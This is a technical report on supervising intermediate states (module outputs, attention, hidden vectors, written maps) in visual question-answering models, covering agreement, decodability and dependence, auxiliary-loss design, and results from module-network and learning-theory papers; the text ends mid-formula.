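# Supervising the intermediate visual and spatial states of question-answering models: effects on accuracy and inspectability

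## Question-answering models with a supervised intermediate state

A visual question-answering model is a neural network that takes a question and an image, or several views of a space, and returns an answer. To produce the answer, it computes intermediate states, such as estimates of where the objects are, weights over regions of the image, vectors of numbers, and sometimes a written description of the room. Ordinary training penalises only errors in the answer, so the intermediate states can take whatever form helps produce it. Researchers can also supervise a state by supplying its correct value for each training example and penalising the network for departing from it. Some do this to improve the answers, others to get a state that a person can check. Most of the evidence comes from research models of 3 to 8 billion parameters or smaller, so any general conclusion about larger systems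 is an extrapolation.

What can happen without such supervision is easiest to see in a case from Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. The input was a picture of two dogs, only one of them black, together with the sentence "All the dogs are black", and the network had to output True or False. It was a neural module network, a design that turns a sentence into a short program and runs each step of the program with its own small learned component, or module. *Learning to Reason* (2017) illustrates the design with the question whether there are as many balls as boxes: look for balls, look for boxes, count them, compare. For the dogs, the program reads

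`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and checks whether the numbers match. An object detector first proposes boxes around the objects in the picture. The `find` module then gives each box a probability that it holds a dog, and `filter` should keep only the black dogs.

The network correctly answered False, but its `find` module had missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to `find` also doing the work that the program assigns to `filter`.

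A collapse like this need not change the answer. If `find` immediately drops the other dog in the half of the program that counts black dogs, `filter` has nothing left to remove. The count is still one, which is correct, and comparing two with one still gives False. *On Explanations of Question Answering Models*, a set of lecture slides (Villarreal and Ye, 2020), shows a sound run and a faulty run of the program, both ending in False. The sound run compares 2.0 with 1.1, and the faulty run compares 1.8 with 1.2. These illustrative counts are not whole numbers because the modules work with probabilities.

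Someone who reads the `find` step to learn what the network detected in the picture would expect it to list all the dogs. Seeing one missing, they would conclude that the network had missed it. That is probably wrong, since the network handled the second dog well enough to answer correctly. The trace would be just as misleading on a picture where the network failed, because a mistake about colour might occur in `find`, where nobody would look for it. The experimenters had supplied the correct program, so the error comes entirely from modules not computing what their names suggest.

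### Training on answers, and on answers plus labels

The designers chose the name `find`, but nothing in training tied the module to that name. The network learned from an answer loss, which penalizes wrong final answers. This gives little guidance on a True-or-False question, because any pair of unequal counts yields False, and the many module outputs that produce unequal counts all receive the same loss.

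An intermediate label narrows the choice by giving the ground-truth value of an intermediate state for one training example, here a set of boxes drawn around both dogs. An auxiliary loss adds a penalty that grows as the state departs from its label, so a `find` module that gives the second dog a low probability is penalized even when the answer is right. Training reduces this loss and the answer loss together. The labels are used only in training, so on a new picture the network has to produce the state by itself, and it can still get it wrong. Because labels take money or effort to produce, many projects label only some of the examples, which is called partial supervision.

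Module outputs are one kind of state among several, and each kind needs its own sort of label.

| Kind of state | What it is | Label it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Module outputs | The result of a named step, such as a probability for each box | The boxes or values that the step should return |
| Attention | Weights over parts of the image, taken as a sign of where the model looks | The regions that matter for the question |
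| Scene descriptions | A list of objects with their properties and relations | The true properties and relations of the objects |
| Hidden vectors | Strings of numbers inside the network, with no meaning on their face | A target to match, such as an encoded picture, a depth map or an outline of each object |
| Written maps | A layout of the objects as seen from above, also known as a cognitive map | The true positions of the objects, and sometimes of the viewpoints |

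Some kinds of intermediate state are easier for a person to read than others. Anyone can read a written map, but reading a hidden vector requires a tool, so calling the state inspectable means something different in each case.

### Three senses of "inspectable"

Calling a state inspectable may mean that it is correct (agreement), that its content is legible (decodability), or that the answer came from it (dependence). Each property comes in degrees and has its own test.

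Agreement is how closely a state matches the one provided by a human annotator or a simulator. For `find[dogs]`, annotators draw a box around every dog, and the experimenter compares the module's picks with those boxes. Two boxes almost never coincide exactly, so Subramanian and colleagues treat them as aligned when their intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) exceeds 0.5. They count a box as picked when the module gives it a probability above 0.5. Recall is the share of the annotators' boxes that the module found, and precision is the share of its picks that match an annotator's box. If an image shows two dogs and the module picks one of them and nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5.

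The same idea extends to written reasoning. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) study vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input and can write out reasoning steps before they answer. A second model separates the steps that describe the image from those that only draw inferences, then judges whether each descriptive step matches the image. It does not judge the inferences, because the image contains nothing to check them against.

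Decodability is whether a person or a separate decoder can read the content of a state. For a written map, the experimenter can test this by asking someone to read it. For hidden vectors, the standard tool is a probe. The experimenter freezes the network, collects its vectors for many inputs, and trains a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether the picture contains a dog. If the classifier does well on inputs that were not in its training data, the property can be decoded from the vectors. A sensible control is to train the same classifier on random labels, which shows how well it can do by memorising.

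The size of the classifier matters too. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use. If a hidden vector still carries most of the image, a powerful enough decoder could work out the scene's depth from it, and the resulting depth map would be produced partly by the decoder's own computation. A poor depth map is also ambiguous, since the vector may lack the information or the decoder may be too weak to extract it.

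Even when a probe reads information accurately from a network's state, the network may not use it. The standard view, as stated in *What do your logits know?* (2026), is that probing measures whether information is available in a state, not whether it has a causal role. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built a case where information was available without having such a role. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training set, they kept only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from the sentence vectors about as well as from those of networks trained on mixed tenses, partly because the networks started from ready-made word vectors that already carried tense. These were small text models, but the reasoning does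 not depend on the input being text.

The remaining property is dependence, which holds when changing the state changes the answer to match. If accuracy falls when an experimenter overwrites the state with noise, the state matters in some way, but the noise might only have disrupted the later layers. A stronger test is to replace the state with a different, well-formed value for which the right answer is already known, and check whether the model gives that answer.

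Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, set out such a test for language models that fill in a checklist or a similar structure before they decide. Call the input x, the structure m and the answer y. They choose tasks in which a fixed rule C computes the correct answer from the structure. In one of them a model marks a student's chemistry answer by ticking weighted items as true or false, and C adds up the weights. The test has two parts:

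1. Without any interference, does the answer follow from the model's own structure, so that y = C(m)?
2. After an edit that turns m into m\*, with x left as it was, does the new answer follow from the edited structure, so that y\* = C(m\*)?

Passing the first part shows only that the model is consistent with itself. It may have reached y directly from x and happened to get the same result as the checklist. This is called a bypass, because the model reaches its answer without using the state that a person is inspecting. Somov and colleagues therefore count an example as a full success only if it passes both parts. Their edits correct structures that were wrong and introduce errors into ones that were right.

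If the model fails the second part, it may have bypassed the checklist, or it may have used the edited checklist but got the sum wrong. To separate these explanations, the experimenters also run a version in which the model passes the checklist to an external tool that applies C.

Nobody can edit a hidden vector by hand in this way, because nobody knows which number to change, but researchers can swap in a vector from another input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes this as an interchange test, in which researchers exchange the state between two inputs that call for different behaviour and check whether the output follows the exchange. For example, if a network uses the vector to count, replacing the vector from a picture of three dogs with one from a picture of two should change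 its answer to two. The survey also warns that interventions on hidden states in general may disturb several features at once. A changed answer is therefore evidence that the state influences the output, but much weaker evidence of how it does so.

An invented example shows how these properties can occur separately. A photograph shows a mug, a lamp and a book on a shelf, in that order from left to right. The question is what stands to the left of the lamp.

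Model A writes the list "mug, lamp, book" and answers "mug". The list is correct and anyone can read it, so it meets the criteria of agreement and decodability. The experimenter then changes the list to "book, lamp, mug", without changing the photograph, and lets the model finish. The model still answers "mug", so the list did not produce the answer.

Without intervention, Model B writes "book, lamp, mug" and answers "book", which is wrong. Correcting the list changes the answer to "mug", so the model shows dependence without agreement. It is arguably the better of the two models for finding and repairing mistakes, because its error is visible in the list and correcting the list also corrects the answer.

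Model C keeps the order of the objects in a hidden vector and does not write it out. Replacing this vector with one from a photograph that shows a different order changes the answer to match, so the state passes the test for dependence. It fails the test for decodability because no decoder tried so far has recovered the order. Its agreement with the shelf is unknown because there is no readable state to compare.

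### Two meanings of "faithful"

Papers in this field often describe a state or an explanation as "faithful", using the word for both agreement and dependence. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human gold labels, because such labels record what the model ought to do. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

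In the same year, Subramanian and colleagues called a module network faithful when its modules return what a human would expect, and measured this with boxes drawn by annotators. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, this is not a test of faithfulness. There is a reason for the usage, though, since the program serves as the explanation in a module network, and it describes the computation accurately only if modules such as `find` and `filter` do what their names say. But the measure doesn't check whether later steps use those modules' outputs. A count module with its own access to the picture could ignore a perfect set of boxes.

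Newer work on vision-language models is also split between defining faithfulness as agreement with the image and defining it as the answer's dependence on the intermediate steps. Uppaal and colleagues call a descriptive step faithful if it accurately reflects the image. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) requires that the visual steps be causally relevant to the answer, and tests this by replacing the image crops that a model zooms in on with crops from the wrong place. The test scores the change in accuracy, so it measures whether answers get worse, not whether they change to what the new crop would imply. The paper's abstract also lists inaccurate visual information, which is a failure of agreement, among the signs of unfaithfulness. *SIFT* (2026), which concerns written reasoning, uses a causal definition in which a trace is faithful if the computation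 it describes produced the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) finds that the literature on explanations conflates the two notions, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. A paper's method usually shows which one it measured. A comparison with labels measures agreement, and an edit or a swap measures dependence. From here on, this report uses "agreement" and "dependence" instead of "faithful".

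## How the extra loss works and why it can change accuracy

Training adjusts a network's weights to make one number smaller. Without intermediate labels, that number is the mean answer loss. An auxiliary loss adds a second term:

`L = (1/N) Σ A_i + λ · (Σ m_i S_i) / (Σ m_i)`

N is the number of training examples, and A_i and S_i are the answer loss and auxiliary loss on example i. The mask m_i is 1 if the example has an intermediate label and 0 otherwise. The experimenter picks the weight λ, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

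The mask allows partial supervision, since an unlabelled example counts in the first term but not the second. In *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019), which concerns questions about written passages, only 5–10% of the questions had such labels. When labels are this sparse, it matters that the second term divides by the number of labelled examples and not by N. If 5% of the examples have labels, dividing by N makes the auxiliary term twenty times smaller, so the same stated λ can give that term very different weights depending on the divisor.

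A mask can also exclude parts of a single example from the loss. Subramanian and colleagues label a detector's box as positive if its intersection over union with an annotated box exceeds 0.75, and as negative if it falls below 0.25. Boxes in between get no label and don't contribute to the loss. Without this middle range, a box around half a dog would have to be labeled as either a dog or not a dog.

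The gradient of each loss measures how the loss changes with a small change in each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. In a module network, the auxiliary loss on `find` has a gradient only for the weights that help compute the output of `find`. Later modules still learn only from the answer loss, and the combined loss doesn't require them to use that output. The auxiliary loss therefore directly rewards agreement between the output of `find` and its target, but not the answer's dependence on that output. A language model that writes a map and then an answer is a partial exception, because the same weights produce both.

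### Which penalty suits which state

| Loss | Penalty | States it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct value | Box probabilities, object properties, attention weights, the words of a written map |
| Squared error | The squared difference from the label, averaged over all the numbers in the state | Depths, coordinates, vectors whose length matters |
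| Cosine | One minus the cosine of the angle between the state and its label | Vectors whose direction carries the content, such as encoded pictures |

Squared error would also work on probabilities, but badly, because it only weakly corrects confident mistakes. Suppose a finder gives a probability p of 0.05 to a box that does hold a dog, so the label t is 1. The network normally computes p by squashing an unbounded score into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that score is p − t, or −0.95. For squared error, the gradient is 2(p − t)p(1 − p), or about −0.09, so the correction is about ten times weaker.

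Squared error on a depth map penalizes small errors less than large ones. Cross-entropy on the words of a written map lacks this advantage. If an object is in column 8, the loss depends only on the probability of writing "8", so it is the same whether the rest of the probability went to column 7 or column 1.

The cosine loss does not depend on vector length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine loss is zero, although their mean squared error is 12.5. The choice between these two losses comes up again with latent visual tokens, the continuous vectors that some vision-language models produce in place of words.

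### Counting black dogs

Suppose a picture has three boxes, containing a black dog, a white dog and a black cat, and the question is "How many black dogs?" The program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. A correct finder outputs (1, 1, 0), the filter removes the white dog, and the count is 1. A finder that also does the filtering, as in the earlier picture of two dogs, outputs (1, 0, 0), and the count is still 1.

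The tie remains when the outputs are probabilities. If the filter multiplies each probability by 1 for a black animal and by 0 for a white one, and the counter adds the results, then the outputs (0.95, 0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.05, 0.05) both give 0.95 + 0 + 0.05 = 1.00. The simplest counter that Subramanian and colleagues try is a plain sum like this. More training on this answer would not separate the two outputs, because the filter multiplies the white dog's probability by 0, so changing that probability cannot affect the count.

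With the label (1, 1, 0) added, each box contributes −ln 0.95 to the first finder's loss, so the mean cross-entropy is about 0.05. For the second finder, the white dog contributes −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, which raises the mean to 1.03. Before averaging, the gradients on the second finder's three scores are −0.05, −0.95 and +0.05. Training therefore pushes the white dog's score up nineteen times as strongly as it adjusts either of the others. Raising this score by 0.95 moves the probability from 0.05 to only 0.12, but the gradient shrinks little until the probability is much higher.

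The label on `find` can also teach `filter` indirectly. If the filter had learned nothing and let everything through, the count with the second finder would be 1.05, which is close enough to the correct answer. Once the label has raised the white dog's score to 0.95, the count becomes 1.95 and the answer loss rises. Because the counter can only add, both losses can fall only if the filter removes the white dog.

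The label doesn't improve accuracy here, because the answer was already right. It would help on a question such as "How many dogs?", where the second finder leads to 1 and the correct answer is 2. If the training questions already include many like this, the answer loss may correct `find` without any boxes. Labels should therefore help accuracy most when different intermediate steps give the same answers on the training questions but different answers on new ones.

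### A task that seemed to need labels

Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, built a task to test whether intermediate labels could help a network that failed without them. Each 64 by 64 pixel black-and-white image contains three Tetris-like shapes, and the network must classify whether all three are of the same kind. The shapes come in four rotations and two sizes. The lower part of the network processes one 8 by 8 patch at a time and outputs eleven numbers, enough for ten kinds of shape and an empty patch. The upper part uses the outputs for all 64 patches to produce the answer. The intermediate labels, or "hints", name the shape in each patch.

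With 40,000 training images, the test error was 3.1% with hints and 36.0% without. With 80,000, it was 0.01% and 12.4%, and a larger network without hints reached 6.7% after a long search for good settings. Most of the standard methods that Gülçehre and Bengio tried stayed near 50%, the error rate expected from guessing. A network trained without hints on about a million freshly generated images still had an error of 27.5%. They concluded that hints make optimisation easier and also regularise training, steering it towards solutions that work on new images.

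Two years later, Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the same task without hints. They used a small, generic five-layer network and training techniques that had become standard in the meantime, including batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser. The network had an error of 1% with 80,000 training images and solved the task completely with about 486,000. Even a reproduction of the older network began to make progress when they trained it for more than a thousand passes through the data.

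So the task did not strictly require hints. Hints made it learnable with the methods available at the time, and they still gave the lowest error at 80,000 images, though the networks differ too much for a direct comparison. Any claim that a visual task "needs" intermediate labels likewise holds only for a particular architecture, optimiser and training budget.

### When to apply the auxiliary loss

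Gülçehre and Bengio also varied when they used the hints. For the results with hints above, they trained the two parts of the network separately, the lower part on hints and then the upper part on answers. In another run, they trained the whole network with hints for one pass through the data, then on answers alone. The test error was 39% after the first pass and zero by the eighteenth pass without hints. They also trained on both losses jointly, with weight λ on the hints and 1 − λ on the answer. They lowered λ from 1 to 0.1 over 10,000 updates, and training converged faster than without hints.

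Joint training penalizes mismatches between the state and its label until training ends, so it suits someone who wants to inspect the state. The drawback is that the network is never trained on the answers alone.

The labels for pretraining can come from a different dataset. Subramanian and colleagues pretrained `find` and `filter` on questions from GQA, whose annotations supply the boxes, so they did not need box labels for every example of their own task. After pretraining, though, the answer loss will not stop `find` from drifting towards different outputs that lead to the same answers.

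Dropping the auxiliary loss late in training carries the same risk. It makes most sense when the labels are good enough to guide the network but too noisy to fit exactly. Assessing inspectability then requires measuring agreement again at the end of training. The zero test error in the shape task does not show whether the eleven numbers still stood for shapes after eighteen passes without hints.

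### Parity, where labels provably help

The shape task turned out to be learnable, but for some other tasks the gap has been proved. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) uses parity as its main example. The network reads d bits and reports whether an unknown half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. Even a network that has identified all but one of the relevant bits is right only half the time, because the missing bit flips the answer as often as not. Gradient descent therefore has almost no slope to follow.

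The intermediate labels give the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the answer. If four of eight bits are relevant, there are two such labels before the answer, and each step combines only two earlier values. Wies and colleagues prove that with these labels the number of training steps grows only polynomially with d. Without them, the error stays near 50% unless the number of steps grows exponentially.

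The positive half of the theorem assumes a wide, simple recurrent network that outputs each intermediate result and takes it back as input. During training the network receives the correct earlier results, but afterwards it uses its own. This mismatch does little harm, because the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. With fifty steps that each fail 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 5% of the time. The main restriction is that each step must depend on a small, fixed number of earlier values.

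The negative result covers only full gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that the stochastic version used in practice can learn parities from a specially constructed starting point. Still, the gap also appeared in an experiment with an ordinary Transformer the size of the language model BERT-base. On 32-bit inputs, it learned easily with the labels but had learned nothing after more than two million steps without them. Wies and colleagues also extend the positive result to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, though the matching negative result there relies on standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory.

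This result applies only partly to visual states. The later steps of a module program fit fairly well, since `filter` and `count` each work from one earlier result. The `find` step and depth maps don't fit, because they depend on thousands of pixels. A written map is close in form, since the model writes it symbol by symbol and then reads it, but the first symbols still have to come from the image. Visual questions are also rarely like parity, where partial skill doesn't help. A network that recognises most dogs gets most counts right, so the answer loss provides a useful gradient. The theorem shows that intermediate labels can make an enormous difference, but it gives no reason to expect one for a typical question about a photograph.

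### How many examples a label is worth

Other theoretical work sets gradient descent aside and studies how many examples are needed to identify the right rule. Suppose a wrong rule gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of inputs. If the examples show only answers, ruling it out takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because only those inputs expose the error. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, observe that the wrong rule will often differ from the right one in its intermediate steps on many more inputs. Examples that include the steps can expose it on those inputs too.

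They measure this with a quantity I. For a given wrong rule, take the probability that it matches the right rule on both the steps and the answer for a random input, and then take minus the logarithm. I is the smallest such value among all the rules whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. If the learner has a finite set H of candidate rules and picks any that fits all its data, the number of examples that suffices for an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, is

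`n = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I`

With answers alone, ε takes the place of I.

As an invented example, suppose every rule that gets more than 1% of dog counts wrong also marks different boxes in at least 40% of pictures. The chance that such a rule matches both the count and the boxes is then at most 0.6, so I is at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51. One picture with boxes would be worth about fifty without. For partial supervision, the denominator becomes γε + I, where γ is the number of examples without intermediate labels for each example with them. Nine pictures without boxes would add 0.09 to the 0.51 from the one with boxes.

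In simulations, the saving varied widely. For small automata that read ten-symbol strings, with their sequence of states as the label, the theory predicted about a 600-fold saving, and the measured saving was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For a simple rule that generates bits one after another, the predicted saving was 6-fold and the measured saving was about 5-fold. Revealing more of an automaton's states helped less and less, because the early ones already excluded most wrong rules.

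Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study how the number of examples a learner needs depends on the length of the chain of steps. They assume that one fixed rule produces every symbol from the symbols before it, and that this rule comes from a class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. If the learner sees the whole chain, the number of examples it needs does not grow with the chain's length. If it sees only the last symbol, the number can grow at almost any rate up to linear, depending on the class. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) study the exact number of examples needed, and the second also studies simpler ways to reach it.

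A written map fits the framework of Altabaa and colleagues best, because it is a chain of symbols from one network. A depth map or hidden vector fits poorly. The framework counts steps as either equal or different, and two real-valued depth maps are almost never equal, so one would first have to round them or set a tolerance. The formula also treats the steps as a second output next to the answer and doesn't require the answer to come from them. A network could therefore get the full reduction in the number of examples it needs and still produce its answer without using the state that people inspect.

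### Labels that make the answers worse

Altabaa and colleagues prove that intermediate labels never hurt, in the sense that I is always at least ε, provided that some rule within the learner's reach gets every answer and every intermediate label right. They also give a counterexample for when no such rule exists. In it, one rule gets all the answers right, but no rule gets the steps right on any input. If the learner counts an example as correct only when both match, every rule is scored as wrong on every example, so the learner has no basis for choosing the one that gets the answers right. It would do better without the labels. The combined loss at the start of this section is less prone to this failure because it scores the two parts separately, but it can still favor a rule that matches the labels more closely and gets fewer answers right.

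Wrong labels are the most obvious way the assumption can fail. Random mistakes mainly make each label less informative, so training needs more labels. Systematic mistakes do more damage. If annotators overlook one dog in five, and nothing in the picture shows which one, the finder minimises its cross-entropy by giving every dog a probability of 0.8. A counter that adds up these probabilities then counts four dogs in a picture of five. The answer loss pushes the count towards five while the auxiliary loss pushes it towards four, and more data of the same kind will not remove the conflict.

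The network may also be too small to learn everything in the labels. A depth map has a value for every pixel, and most pixels show walls, floor and sky. If the question is whether the mug is left of the lamp, nearly all of the auxiliary loss comes from irrelevant pixels. Learning steps unrelated to the answer can take up capacity that a network of limited size needs to answer the question, although in the theory such steps neither help nor harm.

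The labels may also be accurate but describe a poor method. For example, counting dogs by adding up the probabilities of boxes can give too high a total if the detector proposes two overlapping boxes for the same dog, or if it gives a probability of 5% to each of twenty boxes that contain no dog, which adds up to one. Subramanian and colleagues point out both problems. A more flexible counter with access to the image could learn to avoid them, but it could also learn to do what `find` and `filter` are supposed to do. People choose a decomposition partly because they can follow it, whereas a network trained on answers alone is free to find one that works better.

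### When the two losses pull in different directions

All of these problems can show up during training as a conflict between gradients. Let g be the gradient of the answer loss and h that of the auxiliary loss, both taken over the weights they share. The usual test is the cosine of the angle between them, g·h / (|g||h|). After a small step of size η on the combined loss, the answer loss changes by about

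`−η (|g|² + λ g·h)`

The auxiliary loss speeds up progress on the answers if the cosine is positive and slows it if the cosine is negative. In the negative case, the answer loss goes up once λ passes a certain value. For example, with |g| = 1, |h| = 2 and a cosine of −0.5, progress at λ = 0.1 is 90% of what it would be without the auxiliary loss, and at λ = 1 it stops.

In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018), Du, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed using this cosine to signal when an auxiliary loss helps. They proved that their method converges at least to critical points of the main task, where its gradient is zero. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) interprets a cosine of −1 to mean that the auxiliary labels work against the main task, 0 that they have no impact on it, and 1 that they teach the same features and so add nothing useful.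 This guide is useful, but the cosine describes only the current step, and a label that has no effect on the next update can still matter over the whole of training.

The black-dogs example shows how misleading a negative cosine between the answer and auxiliary gradients can be. Suppose the finder outputs (0.95, 0.05, 0.05) and the filter lets everything through, so the count is 1.05. With a squared-error penalty on the count, the answer loss pushes all three scores down slightly, while the label pushes the white dog's score up strongly. The cosine between the two gradients, taken with respect to the three scores, is about −0.58. A rule that discards the auxiliary gradient whenever the cosine is negative would discard it here and preserve the fault the label was meant to correct. Training `find` to do what its name says therefore involves some conflict with the answer loss.

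Many methods correct for conflict automatically, either by adjusting the loss weights during training or by removing the part of each gradient that opposes the other (gradient surgery). The evidence for preferring them to a well-chosen fixed λ is weak. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat the complex methods on popular benchmarks. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025), fixed weights could compete with the specialised methods, though results varied more with the choice of weights. The dynamic weights also settled to constant values late in training, which partly explains why fixed weights do so well. Gradient surgery has little to correct when the cosine is near zero, and *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation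 Using 1% Compute* (2025) reports only marginal gains from it in that case. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that such methods can even harm performance.

The best recent counterevidence comes from medical imaging, in a setting similar to this one. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write reports from X-rays and also learn from auxiliary clinical labels. Its method changes the direction of the combined gradient, lengthens it, and mixes some of the original back in. Across eight existing models, this improved clinical accuracy by an average of 2.3% on one dataset and 1.9% on another, compared with fixed loss weights.

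It is hard to say how much of that gain comes from resolving conflict. Zhang and colleagues report a negative ratio of 53.8% between the two tasks' gradients, but two random directions would oppose each other about half the time. Lengthening the gradient also makes the training steps larger, as a higher learning rate would. The fixed weights were set in advance, so a proper search over λ might have closed some of the gap. *AutoScale* (2025) raises the usual objection that such a search takes several training runs, which is a serious drawback when there are a dozen losses to balance. With one answer loss and one auxiliary loss, only one weight needs tuning, and a handful of runs will usually show whether the labels improve the answers at all.

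## Labels for the outputs of reasoning modules

In a neural module network, a parser writes a program made up of modules, which then run in order. Each module is named for what it should return, so an experimenter can write down the correct output of each step and compare it with the module's actual output.

| Module | What it should do | On images | On text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | Locate everything a word refers to | All the dogs | All the field goals |
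| `filter` | Keep what fits a description | The black dogs | Those in the second quarter |
| `relocate` | Move to something connected | From a dog to its tongue | From a field goal to its kicker |
| `count` | Turn the selection into a number | Two dogs | Two field goals |

In the image network of Subramanian and colleagues, a detector proposes 36 boxes per photograph. A pretrained network called LXMERT then reads the boxes together with the sentence and produces a vector for each box and each word. The `find` module joins the vector for "dogs" to the vector of each box and passes the pair through a small learned layer, which gives the probability that the box belongs in the output. `filter` does the same with "black" and multiplies the result by the probabilities it received. Comparisons use fixed arithmetic. For example, `equal` multiplies the probabilities that the two counts are k, for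 each number k, and adds up the products. Gradients can pass through all these operations, so the answer loss reaches every module.

The text version works on words instead of boxes. Suppose a match report mentions field goals of 19, 36 and 28 yards, the last two in the second quarter, and the question is who kicked the longest field goal of that quarter. The program is `relocate(find-max-num(filter(find)))`. `find` spreads its weight over the three field goals, `filter` moves it to the two from the second quarter, `find-max-num` narrows it to the 36-yard one, and `relocate` shifts it to the kicker's name. The weights on the words of a passage must add up to one, whereas each box in a photograph has its own probability.

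### Labels and architecture on images

Subramanian and colleagues ran their image experiments on NLVR2, a dataset whose examples each pair two photographs with a sentence that is true or false. They supplied the correct programs so that parsing errors could not affect the results, and experts drew the correct boxes for the program steps of 536 examples. The agreement score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed for each example and then averaged. Even perfect modules could reach only 0.89 because the detector misses some objects.

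The experimenters took the labels for `find` and `filter` from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, and used them only for pretraining, alongside GQA's answers. They took only questions about whether something exists, such as "Are there any red cars?", because the programs for those questions need no other modules.

They also changed the architecture by restricting the `count` module and isolating the words. Isolation kept the vector for "llamas" from carrying information from the rest of the sentence. Without it, `find[llamas]` missed every llama in one picture, presumably because the vector also carried information from the word "eating" and no llama there was eating.

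| Version | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Plain sum as counter | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter, labels | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, isolated words, labels | 68.7 | 0.47 |

Agreement rises by 0.36 from the first row to the last, and nearly half of that (0.17) comes from the restricted counter, before any labels are added. With that counter, labels raise agreement by 0.08 and leave accuracy unchanged. Isolating the words as well, without labels, raises agreement by only 0.05 and lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. Adding labels to that version raises agreement by another 0.14 and accuracy by 1.4 points. The labels therefore helped more when `find` had no access to words meant for other modules. No version combined labels with the expressive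 counter, so the results don't show whether labels alone would have made `find` perform only its own task.

The accuracy figures are based on roughly 5,800 examples, so each has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and small differences between rows may be noise. LXMERT without any modules scored 71.7%, so the version with the highest agreement has readable steps but is about three points less accurate.

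The size of the gain in agreement depends on the scoring. The expressive counter's average precision and recall were both 0.39, so its average F1 of 0.11 means that precision and recall were mostly high on different examples. Subramanian and colleagues tried three other ways of scoring, and the last row was ahead under all of them. The gap between the first and last rows was 0.16 when they averaged over individual module calls and 0.37 when they stopped penalising boxes that partly overlapped the right object.

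An F1 of 0.47 is still only about half of what the detector's boxes allow, and scores vary a lot by object. `find` scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.05 for safety pins. Someone inspecting the network could therefore rely on some of its steps far more than on others.

### How a late module takes over earlier steps

The expressive counter multiplies each box's vector by the probability from the previous module, sums the results, and passes the sum through a small network that outputs a number. LXMERT has already mixed information between the boxes and words, so a single box's vector may carry information about the whole scene. The counter can therefore learn to extract the right number from almost any weighting of the boxes. The answer loss is then low and does little to correct `find`. In one published example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but the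 model still output the correct count of three.

A plain sum cannot do this. It has no trainable weights and does not take the box vectors as input, so its count can be corrected only by changing the probabilities. The restricted counter has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones. It also has no information about what is in the boxes, so it still relies on the earlier modules to find the right objects.

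The same problem is more severe in text networks. Subramanian and colleagues tested a module called `extract-answer`, which reads the answer directly from the passage. In networks trained without labelled programs, including it raised answer F1 (the overlap in words between the given and correct answers) from 60.8 to 63.5. It also worsened agreement, raising the error score from 6.9 to 9.5. Whenever the parser chose this module, the named modules got no training on that question, and the shared text encoder learned to do the reasoning internally.

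Removing a module can also distort the others. Without `find-max-num`, a question about the longest touchdown leaves `find` to pick out the longest one by itself. Subramanian and colleagues report that agreement worsened to 8.4 when they removed the sorting and comparison modules. They obtained 6.5 with module labels and 11.2 without them (lower is better), so the 8.4 is evidence of distortion only if the reduced network also had the labels.

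### Module labels on text

The text experiments used DROP, a dataset of questions about passages that call for counting, sorting or arithmetic. Annotators marked the correct spans of words for each step of 215 questions. The error score for a module is

`I = −Σ_i ln(weight on span i)`

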